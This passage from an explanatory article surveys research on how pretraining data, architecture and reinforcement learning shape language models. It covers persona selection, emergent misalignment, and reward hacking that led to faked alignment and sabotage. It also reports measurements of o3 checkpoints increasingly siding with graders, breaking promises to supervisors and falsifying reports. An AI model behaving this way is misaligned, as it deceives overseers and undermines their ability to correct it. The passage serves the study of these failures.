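| 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

The earliest checkpoint learned almost nothing from either correct or random rewards. The next learned only from correct rewards, and the last sometimes improved even with random ones. This last result is fragile. The improvement appeared in four of eight runs, and across twelve checkpoints from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

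Two earlier checkpoints make a closer comparison, because both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning. With correct rewards, the checkpoint taken after 462 billion tokens reached 8.5% in the best of four runs. The one taken after 839 billion tokens reached 55% in its best run and 16.5% in its worst. Starting accuracy therefore did not determine how much each could learn. It also did not predict how much a single checkpoint would learn on different tasks, since the 462-billion-token checkpoint went from 3% to 97% with correct rewards on questions about invented people and cities.

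Mao and colleagues call the missing property *reachability*. For a model with weights θ and a training budget B,

reachability = the highest average score that any permitted training procedure can attain from θ within B.

By this definition, potential depends on the budget and the procedure as well as on the model. But the definition is a label for the result, not an explanation, since the usual way to find a model's reachability is to train it.

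The comparison also does not show whether the difference lay in the outputs. The researchers scored each model on the answer it wrote by choosing its most probable next token at every step. A model that gives the right answer 30% of the time when sampled and one that gives it once in a million attempts can both score zero this way. The later checkpoint may have given correct answers often enough for reinforcement learning to find them, in which case a complete list of output probabilities would have shown the difference. Starting scores can also reflect the grading. At the end of main pretraining, the model scored 2.5%, partly because it often answered a question and then invented another, and the grader read the wrong number. Ignoring the invented question raised its score to 41.5%.

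In another experiment, Mao and colleagues removed differences in the training samples. They took the checkpoint from the end of main pretraining and the one from 5 billion tokens later, and had each one answer 500 questions four times. They assigned random rewards to the answers and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. They repeated the experiment 16 times.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that trained on them | Score before | Average score after | Best score after |
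|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

The counting argument about misdirected rewards cannot explain the difference between two checkpoints that trained on the same answers, because the same mistakes earned credit in both cases. But the evidence is weaker than the best scores suggest. Only one of six planned statistical comparisons was significant after correction. It showed that when both checkpoints trained on the earlier one's answers, the later one's score changed more, regardless of direction. The results also change under the improved grading, where both checkpoints responded to training but in opposite directions. The earlier one fell from 41.5% to between 21% and 29%, while the later one rose from 14.5% to about 39%.

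Random rewards can have such effects because individual updates can be nonzero even though they average to zero. Mao and colleagues prove that the spread of possible updates depends on the model and the prompts. In one test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Scores changed by more than 10 points in half of the 32 runs, rising in some and falling in others, and the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also replaced the instruction, none of 32 runs changed by more than 10 points.

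The scoring method may turn this drift into large gains. Suppose a model begins a useful kind of solution 45% of the time and a useless kind 55% of the time. If it always writes the most probable continuation, it never uses the useful kind. A random shift from 45% to 55% makes it use the useful kind every time, while a shift from 45% to 35% leaves the score unchanged. A model close to such a threshold could appear to have learned a skill on its own when its probabilities had moved only slightly.

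### What the weights add

None of these experiments compares two language models with identical output probabilities and different weights. The two checkpoints that trained on the same answers, for instance, initially gave those answers different probabilities. But models with identical outputs can still learn differently, as the coin learners with equal predictions but different firmness did. This is true even of a network with only two weights.

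A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, because its output depends only on the product ab. A small step of gradient descent changes that product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the same training example moves the second network's output about 50 times as far. The difference would disappear if both networks trained until they reached the same unique optimum, but fine-tuning usually stops earlier, and without a penalty there may be many optima.

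A prior that could predict the result of a real run would therefore have to include the starting model's typical answers and also the probabilities of good answers it rarely gives, which determine coverage. Those probabilities are still part of the output distribution, and researchers could estimate many of them with enough sampling. The prior would also have to describe how raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others, which depends on the weights. Zhao and colleagues saw such an effect across problems when training on GSM8K raised a billion-parameter model's score on the harder MATH-500 from 33.4% to 43.8%, even though the objective set no target for those problems. The prediction would also depend on the algorithm and the training prompts, as the results with expert iteration and random tokens indicate.

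The weights' contribution can come from the pretraining data rather than the architecture. The two small models that began with similar mixtures of functions and tagged code had the same architecture. The planned difference between them was that one model's corpus contained the tagged code four times and the other's contained it eight times. The extra copies barely changed how often the model initially wrote tagged code, but they changed which format reinforcement learning selected.

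## Experiments that separate the architecture from the data

The two small models that converged on different formats had the same architecture but were trained on different data. Measuring the architecture's effect requires training different architectures on the same data. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this. Others keep one architecture and compare trained starting weights with random ones. Most of the networks are small, and very few of the experiments include reinforcement learning.

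### Giving different networks the same bias

Bencomo and colleagues asked whether very different architectures could acquire the same inductive bias through their starting weights. They trained 430 models of four types. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects each unit to every unit in the next layer and assumes almost nothing about its input. A convolutional network suits images. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer uses attention to compare the items directly.

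The starting weights come from meta-learning. The algorithm picks a small practice task, takes one training step on a few examples and measures the error on other examples from the same task. It then adjusts the starting weights so that the error after that one step would have been lower, and moves on to another task. After tens of thousands of practice tasks, the network can learn much of a new task in a single step.

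In the simplest test, the networks learned concepts such as "red and small". The 16 possible objects varied in color, shape, size and pattern, and the networks received them as images or as strings of four bits. The table shows accuracy on new concepts after ten examples.

| Architecture and input | Random starting weights, 200 steps | Learned starting weights, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, images | 77.5% | 93.5% |
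| Convolutional network, images | 84.2% | 93.7% |
| LSTM, images | 81.8% | 94.6% |
| Transformer, images | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| MLP, bits | 79.9% | 93.6% |
| LSTM, bits | 85.9% | 94.7% |
| Transformer, bits | 80.4% | 93.8% |

The gap between the best and worst networks was 8.4 percentage points when they started from random weights and 1.2 when they started from learned weights. Scores near the top of the scale have less room to differ, but the ratio of the worst network's errors to the best's also fell, from 1.6 to 1.2.

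This was a favorable case for learned weights. There are only 65,536 ways to label 16 objects, and the first phase of practice alone included 40,000 tasks, so a new concept was never very far from a familiar one. The method also learned how fast and in which direction to change each weight, which ordinary pretraining does not do.

Modular arithmetic was a harder test. The networks had to learn the remainder after division by some number m from noisy examples. Networks that had practiced on odd values of m made larger errors on even values, but these errors were still far smaller than those of networks with random starting weights. When the networks practiced on values from 1 to 20 and were then tested on values from 21 to 40, every architecture failed. The LSTM that read bits had a mean squared error of 0.02 on familiar values and 113 on the new ones, even with an example for every input.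 The same kind of LSTM starting from random weights had an error of 38 after one step. One of the practiced LSTMs kept predicting curves like those for the old values of m, although the new examples clearly followed a different pattern. Its learned bias was too strong for the new evidence to correct, as with the firmer of the two priors in the coin example.

Results on handwritten character recognition followed a third pattern. The networks saw five examples of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and then classified new drawings of them, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

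| Architecture | Random starting weights | Practice on 30 alphabets | Practice on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

The transformer came within about five points of the convolutional network after broad practice, but fell 34 points behind after practice on ancient alphabets alone. Practice on only the seven Middle Eastern or five European alphabets worked almost as well as broad practice, so the number of alphabets does not explain the larger gap. The LSTM did badly throughout, the clearest sign in these experiments that good starting weights cannot always make up for an unsuitable architecture.

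Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights, except when a network must generalize well beyond its practice tasks. If language models are similar, architecture should have little effect on ordinary requests and more on unusual ones. The comparison is loose, though, because meta-learning optimizes weights for fast adaptation, whereas pretraining optimizes them only for next-token prediction.

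### Left, right and longer strings

Pretrained transformers have some biases that theory does not predict from their architecture. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) looked for such biases in two basic skills: retrieving a character from a string and copying the string.

Suppose the string is "k 7 m 2 p" and the query is "m". The character to the right is 2, and the character to the left is 7. To find out whether a transformer should be better in one direction, the researchers used C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. At each position, a program can count how many positions up to that point have some property, compare counts, and combine the answers with "and" and "not". Their version can also look back a fixed distance, for example to the previous character.

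Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that if a C-RASP program can solve a task, then under an idealized model of training, a transformer that learns the task on short inputs will also solve it on longer ones. Experiments suggest that the transformer will fail on longer inputs if no such program exists, but nobody has proved this.

For a query that occurs once, the program is short. It records which pairs of neighboring characters have appeared. To retrieve the character to the right of "m", it looks for a pair that begins with "m" and finds "m2". To retrieve the character to the left, it looks for a pair that ends with "m" and finds "7m". The programs are otherwise the same, so the theory gives no reason for one direction to be harder.

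Repeated characters make some tasks harder. In "m 2 k m 7", "m" appears twice, followed first by "2" and then by "7". A program can identify the first "m", because each position can check whether an "m" came earlier. It cannot identify the last "m" in the same way, because no position has access to later characters. Veitsman and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can retrieve the character on either side of the last occurrence, or copy strings with repeated characters in either direction.

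They then tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 50 characters. The models learned each task from five examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Retrieval was better to the right than to the left for every model, prompt and length, and copying forward was better than copying backward. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" did not cause it. Instruction-tuned versions also had the gap.

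It also appeared in a practical task. Given a list of software changes, Llama models reproduced the identifiers almost perfectly in the listed order, but less accurately in reverse order.

Pretraining is the likely cause. Transformers contain "induction heads", parts of the attention mechanism that help predict the next token by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying whatever followed it. Mirror-image heads can copy whatever preceded that occurrence, but Veitsman and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary text does less to encourage them. Disabling either type of head ruined copying in its own direction and barely affected copying in the other.

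The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task to see which weaknesses training could remove. Training inputs had up to 100 tokens, and test inputs had 101 to 200. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. On the longer inputs, the model remained perfect on the six tasks with a C-RASP program, but its accuracy fell on the four without one. Small transformers trained from scratch showed the same pattern.

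The preference for the right therefore seems to come from the pretraining data, and a modest amount of supervised training can remove it. The limit on length seems to come from the architecture, since neither pretraining nor fine-tuning removed it. The evidence for the first claim is incomplete, because the researchers measured the preference mainly in Llama and Qwen but fine-tuned only GPT-2.

At familiar lengths, C-RASP poorly predicted which tasks the large models did well. They copied short strings with repeated characters almost perfectly, although no C-RASP program can do this at every length. They also often failed to retrieve the neighbor of the first occurrence, a task that a C-RASP program can solve.

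The predicted weakness appeared when the large models copied meaningless Latin-style paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Their errors almost always began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, perhaps because the meaning of the text helped them track their position. Training on longer inputs should also raise the limit, and the researchers leave open whether it matters for models trained on very long contexts.

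### What a pretrained feature costs

Both kinds of bias appear in the formula that Anguita and colleagues derived for their simple two-layer network, a diagonal linear network. Each feature has two weights, and their product is the feature's coefficient, which determines how much the feature adds to the output.

After pretraining, the researchers keep what the first layer has learned and reset the output layer, so that the network's output is zero for every input. Fine-tuning inherits the features but none of the answers, and any influence of pretraining has to come through the weights. Fine-tuning favors the solution with the lowest total penalty, or cost. For a feature that ends up with coefficient z, the cost is

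cost(z) = (s/4) · [ 1 − √(1 + u²) + u·arcsinh(u) ], where u = 2z/s.

The quantity s measures how ready the feature is for use:

s = 2c(1 + λ) · ( 1 + √(1 + (b/c)²) ) + γ².

Here b is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, so it reflects the pretraining data. The developer chooses the other three quantities. The parameter c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The parameter λ is the balance between the layers, and it runs from −1, when all of that scale is in the output layer, to 1, when it is all in the first layer. The parameter γ is the size of the output weights after the reset. A larger s makes a feature easier for fine-tuning to use.

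When c = 1, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature that pretraining did not use (b = 0) has s = 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, and the penalty for giving it a coefficient of 1 is about 0.12. A feature with a pretrained coefficient of 3 has s = 2 × (1 + √10) ≈ 8.3, and the penalty for giving it a coefficient of 1 is about 0.06.

Suppose that these two features always occur together in the fine-tuning data, and that the correct output is 1 whenever they do. Any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The pair that requires the smallest change to the weights is proportional to the two values of s, so the pretrained feature gets 0.68 and the unused one 0.32. If a later input contains only the pretrained feature, the network's output is 0.68. Without pretraining, the two features would have had equal coefficients, and the output would have been 0.5. Because the fine-tuning data are the same in both cases,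 this difference measures the bias from the pretrained weights.

The network falls into one of four regimes, depending on c, λ and γ. Researchers call training "rich" when it develops a few useful features and "lazy" when it barely changes the features and the network relies on many of them.

| Regime | How the cost grows with the coefficient | Influence of pretraining | Typical settings |
|---|---|---|---|
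| Rich, independent of pretraining | In proportion | None | λ near −1, γ near 0 |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | With the square | Strong | c near 0, λ near 1 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | With the square | None | c or γ very large |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | In between | Moderate | c and γ small, λ intermediate |

Pretraining has little effect in the two independent regimes. In the example, the penalty on the unused feature was about twice the penalty on the pretrained one. Raising γ to 10 reduces that ratio to 1.04, because the large new output weights outweigh what the first layer learned. Lowering λ to −0.99 instead reduces the ratio to 1.24.

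Anguita and colleagues prove that no setting gives a network both the strongest preference for using few features and the strongest preference for reusing pretrained ones. The best compromise depends on which pretraining features the new task needs. The lazy, dependent regime generalizes best when the task needs exactly the features that pretraining used, and the rich, dependent regime does better when it needs only some of them. If the task needs entirely different features, the network does best close to the rich regime that does not depend on pretraining.

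The balance λ is especially informative because it doesn't affect the solution that pretraining finds in this kind of network. Two networks with different λ can therefore have identical outputs after pretraining but reach different solutions on the same fine-tuning data, even when both train to zero error.

In a larger test, the researchers trained an image network on 98 of the 100 categories in a standard dataset and fine-tuned it on the remaining two, repeating this for 50 random choices of categories. As the theory predicts, starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved generalization after fine-tuning, and increasing the scale of the whole network made it worse, although the individual settings did not always rank in a consistent order. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, a smaller initial scale in the first layer also generally helped.

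The theory describes supervised training that continues until the error is zero. Developers usually stop earlier and do not reset a language model's outputs, so it is hard to tell which regime a given language model is in. But a pretrained model can become a capable assistant after seeing only thousands of examples, so ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to fall in the regimes where the effects of pretraining are lost.

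### Changing the architecture of a language model

The closest large-scale comparison is *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). It compares Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, with a model of about the same size in which recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet replace three quarters of the attention layers. An attention layer can access earlier tokens individually, while a recurrent layer compresses those tokens into a memory of fixed size. The two models had nearly the same pretraining, on up to 6 trillion tokens.

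The hybrid reached the same accuracy as the transformer on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. After the main phase of pretraining, the hybrid was 2.5 points behind the transformer on code, but after a further phase on selected data it was slightly ahead.

The researchers then put the hybrid through part of Olmo 3's post-training: supervised training on long reasoning, then supervised training on instructions, then DPO. They changed the long-reasoning data slightly and used the same data as Olmo 3 for the other two stages. The table shows scores before and after DPO.

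| Benchmark | Olmo 3, before | Olmo 3, after | Hybrid, before | Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of replies) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 25.6 | 56.3 |

The two models started level on AIME 2024, but the same preference data raised the transformer's score by 16.8 points and the hybrid's by 3.4. The hybrid gained more in the quality of its replies. This is direct evidence that two architectures can respond differently to the same fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show that architecture alone caused the difference, because the models also differed in their pretrained knowledge and in their training for long inputs. The developers had designed the post-training data for Olmo 3, and Merrill and colleagues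 expect that adapting it would help the hybrid.

Some of the gap in reasoning may also come from numerical errors in running the model rather than from what it learned. The hybrid's scores fell sharply unless the researchers used particular software settings for generating text, apparently because small rounding errors build up in the recurrent memory.

An architecture that does well on one kind of data can also do badly on another. In smaller experiments, Merrill and colleagues found that a model with only Gated DeltaNet layers beat a transformer at all seven sizes tested, up to a billion parameters. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that Gated DeltaNet and four other recurrent designs did worse than a transformer on two artificial sequence-prediction tasks. In the same paper, a transformer's ability to repeat earlier text appeared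 sooner when its training started with strings of balanced brackets or patterns from cellular automata, even after counting the additional tokens.

Architecture and data can't always be separated cleanly, because developers can use data to choose an architecture. Teney and colleagues did this in a study of more than 6,000 language models with 40 to 120 million parameters. They let a model learn the shapes of two of its nonlinear functions on one dataset, then froze those shapes and trained new models from random weights. Only 128 numbers were carried over from the old models to the new ones.

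Shapes learned on natural language also worked well for code and were about as good as the standard ones for mathematics. Shapes learned on mathematics made models worse at language and code. Shapes learned on text with its tokens scrambled gave very poor results, so the useful shapes must depend on more than the frequency of each token. The 128 numbers that define the shapes are part of the new models' architecture, but they were learned from data.

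*Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) includes reinforcement learning in its comparison of architectures. Its models went through pretraining, training on longer inputs, supervised training on about 80,000 reasoning examples, and 230 steps of GRPO. The paper reports that a hybrid reasoned about as well as leading transformers trained under the same regimes. Similar scores are weak evidence that architecture has no influence. The supervised stage may have made the models more alike before reinforcement learning began, and models with similar scores can still differ in how they solve problems or treat users. Merrill and colleagues measured only how quickly their hybrid could generate text for reinforcement learning, and did not test its safety.

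### From supervised tuning to reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from supervised training, and the way a model learns can change what it generalizes. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues showed this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave the model facts about invented celebrities, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. In the important cases, the facts always put the name before the description, and the test gave a description and asked for the matching name.

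The model scored almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt but close to zero after fine-tuning, when it always favored names that had been answers in training. Both tests used the same facts and the same family of model, so the difference came from how the model received the information.

The failure was not a fixed limit of the architecture. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings and reversals of the facts, then added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the one with the facts in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals on another set of invented facts that formed a larger connected system.

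If the model's own reasoning includes useful inferences, reinforcement learning could reinforce them in much the same way as the added data did. It could equally reinforce a shortcut that happens to earn reward. Lampinen and colleagues tested neither possibility.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in coverage. If a model rarely retrieves the character on the left correctly, a bias that supervised training removes quickly could last much longer under reinforcement learning, even if the architecture could represent the solution.

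The limits on length seem more likely to carry over, because a reward on short inputs does not specify what the model should do on long ones. But these limits apply to models that answer directly. A reasoning model could number the characters before copying them, which would make every item unique, or write a short program to copy them. Reinforcement learning might teach it to do either, and the limit would then remain in the network without affecting the final answer.

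Model size adds further uncertainty. The networks in the study by Bencomo and colleagues had at most eight layers, with narrow hidden layers. After the same pretraining and reinforcement learning, models of different sizes have also differed in which answer format they used most. The small experiments show convincingly that starting weights can outweigh architecture, and that architecture can still matter on unfamiliar inputs, but we cannot infer from them how large either effect is in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

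A more decisive experiment would give two architectures the same output probabilities before reinforcement learning. Researchers could approximate this by training one network to reproduce another's outputs, as Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema did in 2020 to make different architectures behave alike. The researchers could then train both networks on the same prompts and rewards, with the same KL penalty, and test them on prompts that neither had seen. Both networks would have almost the same posterior target, so consistent differences across repeated runs would have to come from the architectures or their weights.

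## Whether character and motives come from pretraining text or from reward

The posterior formula sets a target only for the training prompts, so it cannot be used to predict how a model trained on coding problems will discuss politics or react to news that its developer plans to shut it down. People call a consistent pattern in such responses the model's character, and the goals the responses seem to serve its motives. Some researchers trace both to the people and machines that appear in the pretraining text. Others expect heavy reinforcement learning to reshape the model's character and motives around whatever earns reward.

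### Many characters, one Assistant

Marks and colleagues argue in their persona selection model that character and motives come from pretraining text. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a network has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining on a vast number of such texts teaches it to simulate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Chat software then presents each conversation as a script with two parts, the user and the "Assistant", and the network writes the Assistant's lines. According to the theory, post-training refines the network's representation of the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

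For each training example, the theory asks what sort of character would give this response to this prompt. In symbols, with c for a character, x for the prompt and y for the response,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c | x) · P(y | x, c).

The pretraining text supplies both factors on the right-hand side. P(c | x) is how plausible the character was as the Assistant before training on the example, and P(y | x, c) is how likely that character would be to respond this way. Training makes the Assistant more like the characters who fit the example, including in traits unrelated to it. The theory therefore predicts behavior on prompts that fine-tuning never covered.

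### What insecure code implies

In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. Its answers in conversations unrelated to code then began to include wishes to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

The Bayesian step can produce such a spread. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 1% that the Assistant is malicious, 19% that it is careless and 80% that it is competent and honest. A malicious programmer would leave a security hole in 90% of answers, a careless one in 10% and a competent, honest one in 0.1%. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice from 1% to 31%, and four raise it to 99.7%. A malicious character would also say malicious things about other subjects.

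The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If careless programmers left the same holes as often as malicious ones, the probability of malice would level off at 5%. A supporter of the theory could then have explained a nearly harmless model just as easily, by saying that most insecure code comes from honest mistakes. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. This experiment leaves less room for choosing the numbers afterward, because hardly anyone but a nineteenth-century writer would do both.

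Later work found signs of such characters inside the network. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and identified an internal feature that had become more active. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and turning it up or down made the misaligned behaviour stronger or weaker. The harmful training seems to have strengthened a feature that the model had already learned in pretraining.

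Training on the same answers no longer causes broad misalignment if the user explicitly asks for insecure code in the training prompts. Developers use this remedy, which is called *inoculation prompting*. On the Bayesian account, an honest assistant and a malicious one would both write insecure code when asked, so the example favours neither. But the network may simply have learned to write insecure code when a prompt requests it, which would explain the result without any inference about character.

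Reward can cause the same kind of spread. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Hubinger (2025), taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its real models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour during training and attempt sabotage, even in the code for the team's own paper. The reward explains the cheating, and the persona selection model offers an explanation for the other behaviour.

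### Traits that appear early in pretraining

If post-training selects an existing character, the network should represent character traits before post-training begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for these representations in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They had each checkpoint continue text about a character with some trait, such as cruelty, and about a character with the opposite trait. The difference between the network's average internal activity in the two cases is a *persona vector*. Adding this vector to the network's activity while it writes should make the trait stronger.

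Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, about as soon as the model could write coherently enough to test. The vector for cruelty reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens of training, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. The results were similar in a second open model.

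The researchers also measured the vectors' effects after each stage of post-training. The effects of the cruelty and sycophancy vectors fell mainly during DPO, and RLVR reduced them only slightly more. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Any network that predicts fiction well has to represent cruelty, whatever later determines its own behaviour. The method also finds only the traits that researchers look for, so it could not have revealed a new motive that reinforcement learning created. Lu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing selection. They found an internal direction that marks a chat model's identity as an assistant. The same direction already existed in the pretrained model, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

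### Changing what the text says about AI

Experiments that alter the pretraining text give stronger evidence about causes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model had ordinary web text, and another had text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

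Each question in the test put an "AI assistant" in a situation, such as designing its own successor, and offered two actions: one aligned with its developers' wishes, and one that gave it more power or protected its own goals. The invented documents covered situations from only one of the two sets of questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

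| Pretraining text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to situations the documents had not covered. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in situations the documents covered, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI.

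The model trained on text about misaligned AI was the most misaligned of the four before post-training, but afterward it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. Simple Bayesian updating on two fixed characters, one aligned and one misaligned, cannot produce this reversal, because the same evidence would multiply the odds by the same factor in both models. The documents may have changed the characters. If they made the misaligned character more distinctive, post-training could have ruled it out more easily, and Tice and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. However, examples of misaligned AI added only near the end of pretraining caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

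These models were small, each condition had only one pretraining run, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment in tests. The most important limitation for the dispute over reward is that post-training included no reinforcement learning.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a closer test of how text affects later learning. Chloe Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux, to pro-American values. They trained another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to affordability. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of those preferences. Afterward, the first copy leaned toward pro-American positions on policy,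 while the second favored accessible products in art and fashion.

The statements about cheese fit both explanations equally well, so the earlier documents must have determined how the preference spread. In a more serious test, a model faced shutdown, and reading about the reasons for a developer's rules reduced its harmful behaviour from 54% to 7%. Li's team has not tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning either.

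### How much the character explains

Even if pretraining text shapes the Assistant, the Assistant may not account for all of a system's behaviour. Marks and colleagues consider a range of possibilities. In one, the network resembles an operating system that runs a simulation, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the simulated character. In another, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. Researchers often picture such a network as a "shoggoth", an alien monster wearing a friendly mask.

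An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a pretrained model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for answering well while denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to speak as Alice on most subjects and as Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the system as a whole would be deceiving the user. Someone who knew everything about Alice and Bob would still miss the deception unless they also knew the rule for switching between them.

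One experiment counts against the strictest version of the theory, in which a post-trained model is still a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the preferred task's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, the pretrained model usually gave the two sides about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even for text outside the Assistant's turns. The network may have a goal of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may have carried over into its predictions of other text.

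Marks and colleagues expect personas to explain most behaviour for now, partly because of inductive bias. A pretrained network already has flexible machinery for simulating agents, and adapting it should be easier than building new machinery. But reinforcement learning can also create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in networks that started with random weights and learned to play superhuman chess. Marks and colleagues think it would have more opportunity to do this in language models if it ran for much longer. They did not get the impression that their theory became less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

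### Siding with the grader

Critics think heavy reinforcement learning will gradually change or replace the character. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, the assistant's idea of honesty shifts until convenient falsehoods no longer count as lies, and the assistant comes to pursue useful subgoals, such as acquiring resources, for their own sake.

A more specific concern is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that serves its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents in which graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another, and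 a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies then follow the grader's supposed preference, that preference must influence them more than the users' does.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They tested conflicts that pitted the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. On average across 14 coding tests, the model became more likely to side with the grader during training, though the increase was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

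Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a task that tempted the model to falsify reports showed a similar pattern. All the checkpoints came from the same pretrained model, so differences in pretraining text cannot explain the change. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents, and found none that accounted for the results. The released version of o3 did have safety training, so these figures do not describe how it behaves.

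Explicitly training a model to cheat for reward seems to strengthen its tendency to favour the grader. On one coding-style test, the gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points for a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the same training increased the gap from 2 points to 15, so the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Models can also learn to cheat without being explicitly taught. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), models often found and exploited loopholes in four kinds of game that rewarded this.

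A supporter of the persona selection model could also describe the late o3 checkpoint as a character, perhaps an ambitious student who cares only about the exam. Human writing contains many such characters. But the theory did not predict that this one would become more prominent as training continued.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The earlier results on on-policy training suggest why reward-seeking could become stronger. Suppose a model can succeed in each training environment in two ways. It can use a habit that works only in that environment, which it tries in 10% of attempts, or it can work out what the grader rewards, which it tries in 0.1% of attempts but which works everywhere. Training strengthens a strategy in proportion to how often the model uses it. With a single environment, the habit therefore strengthens 100 times as fast as reward-seeking.

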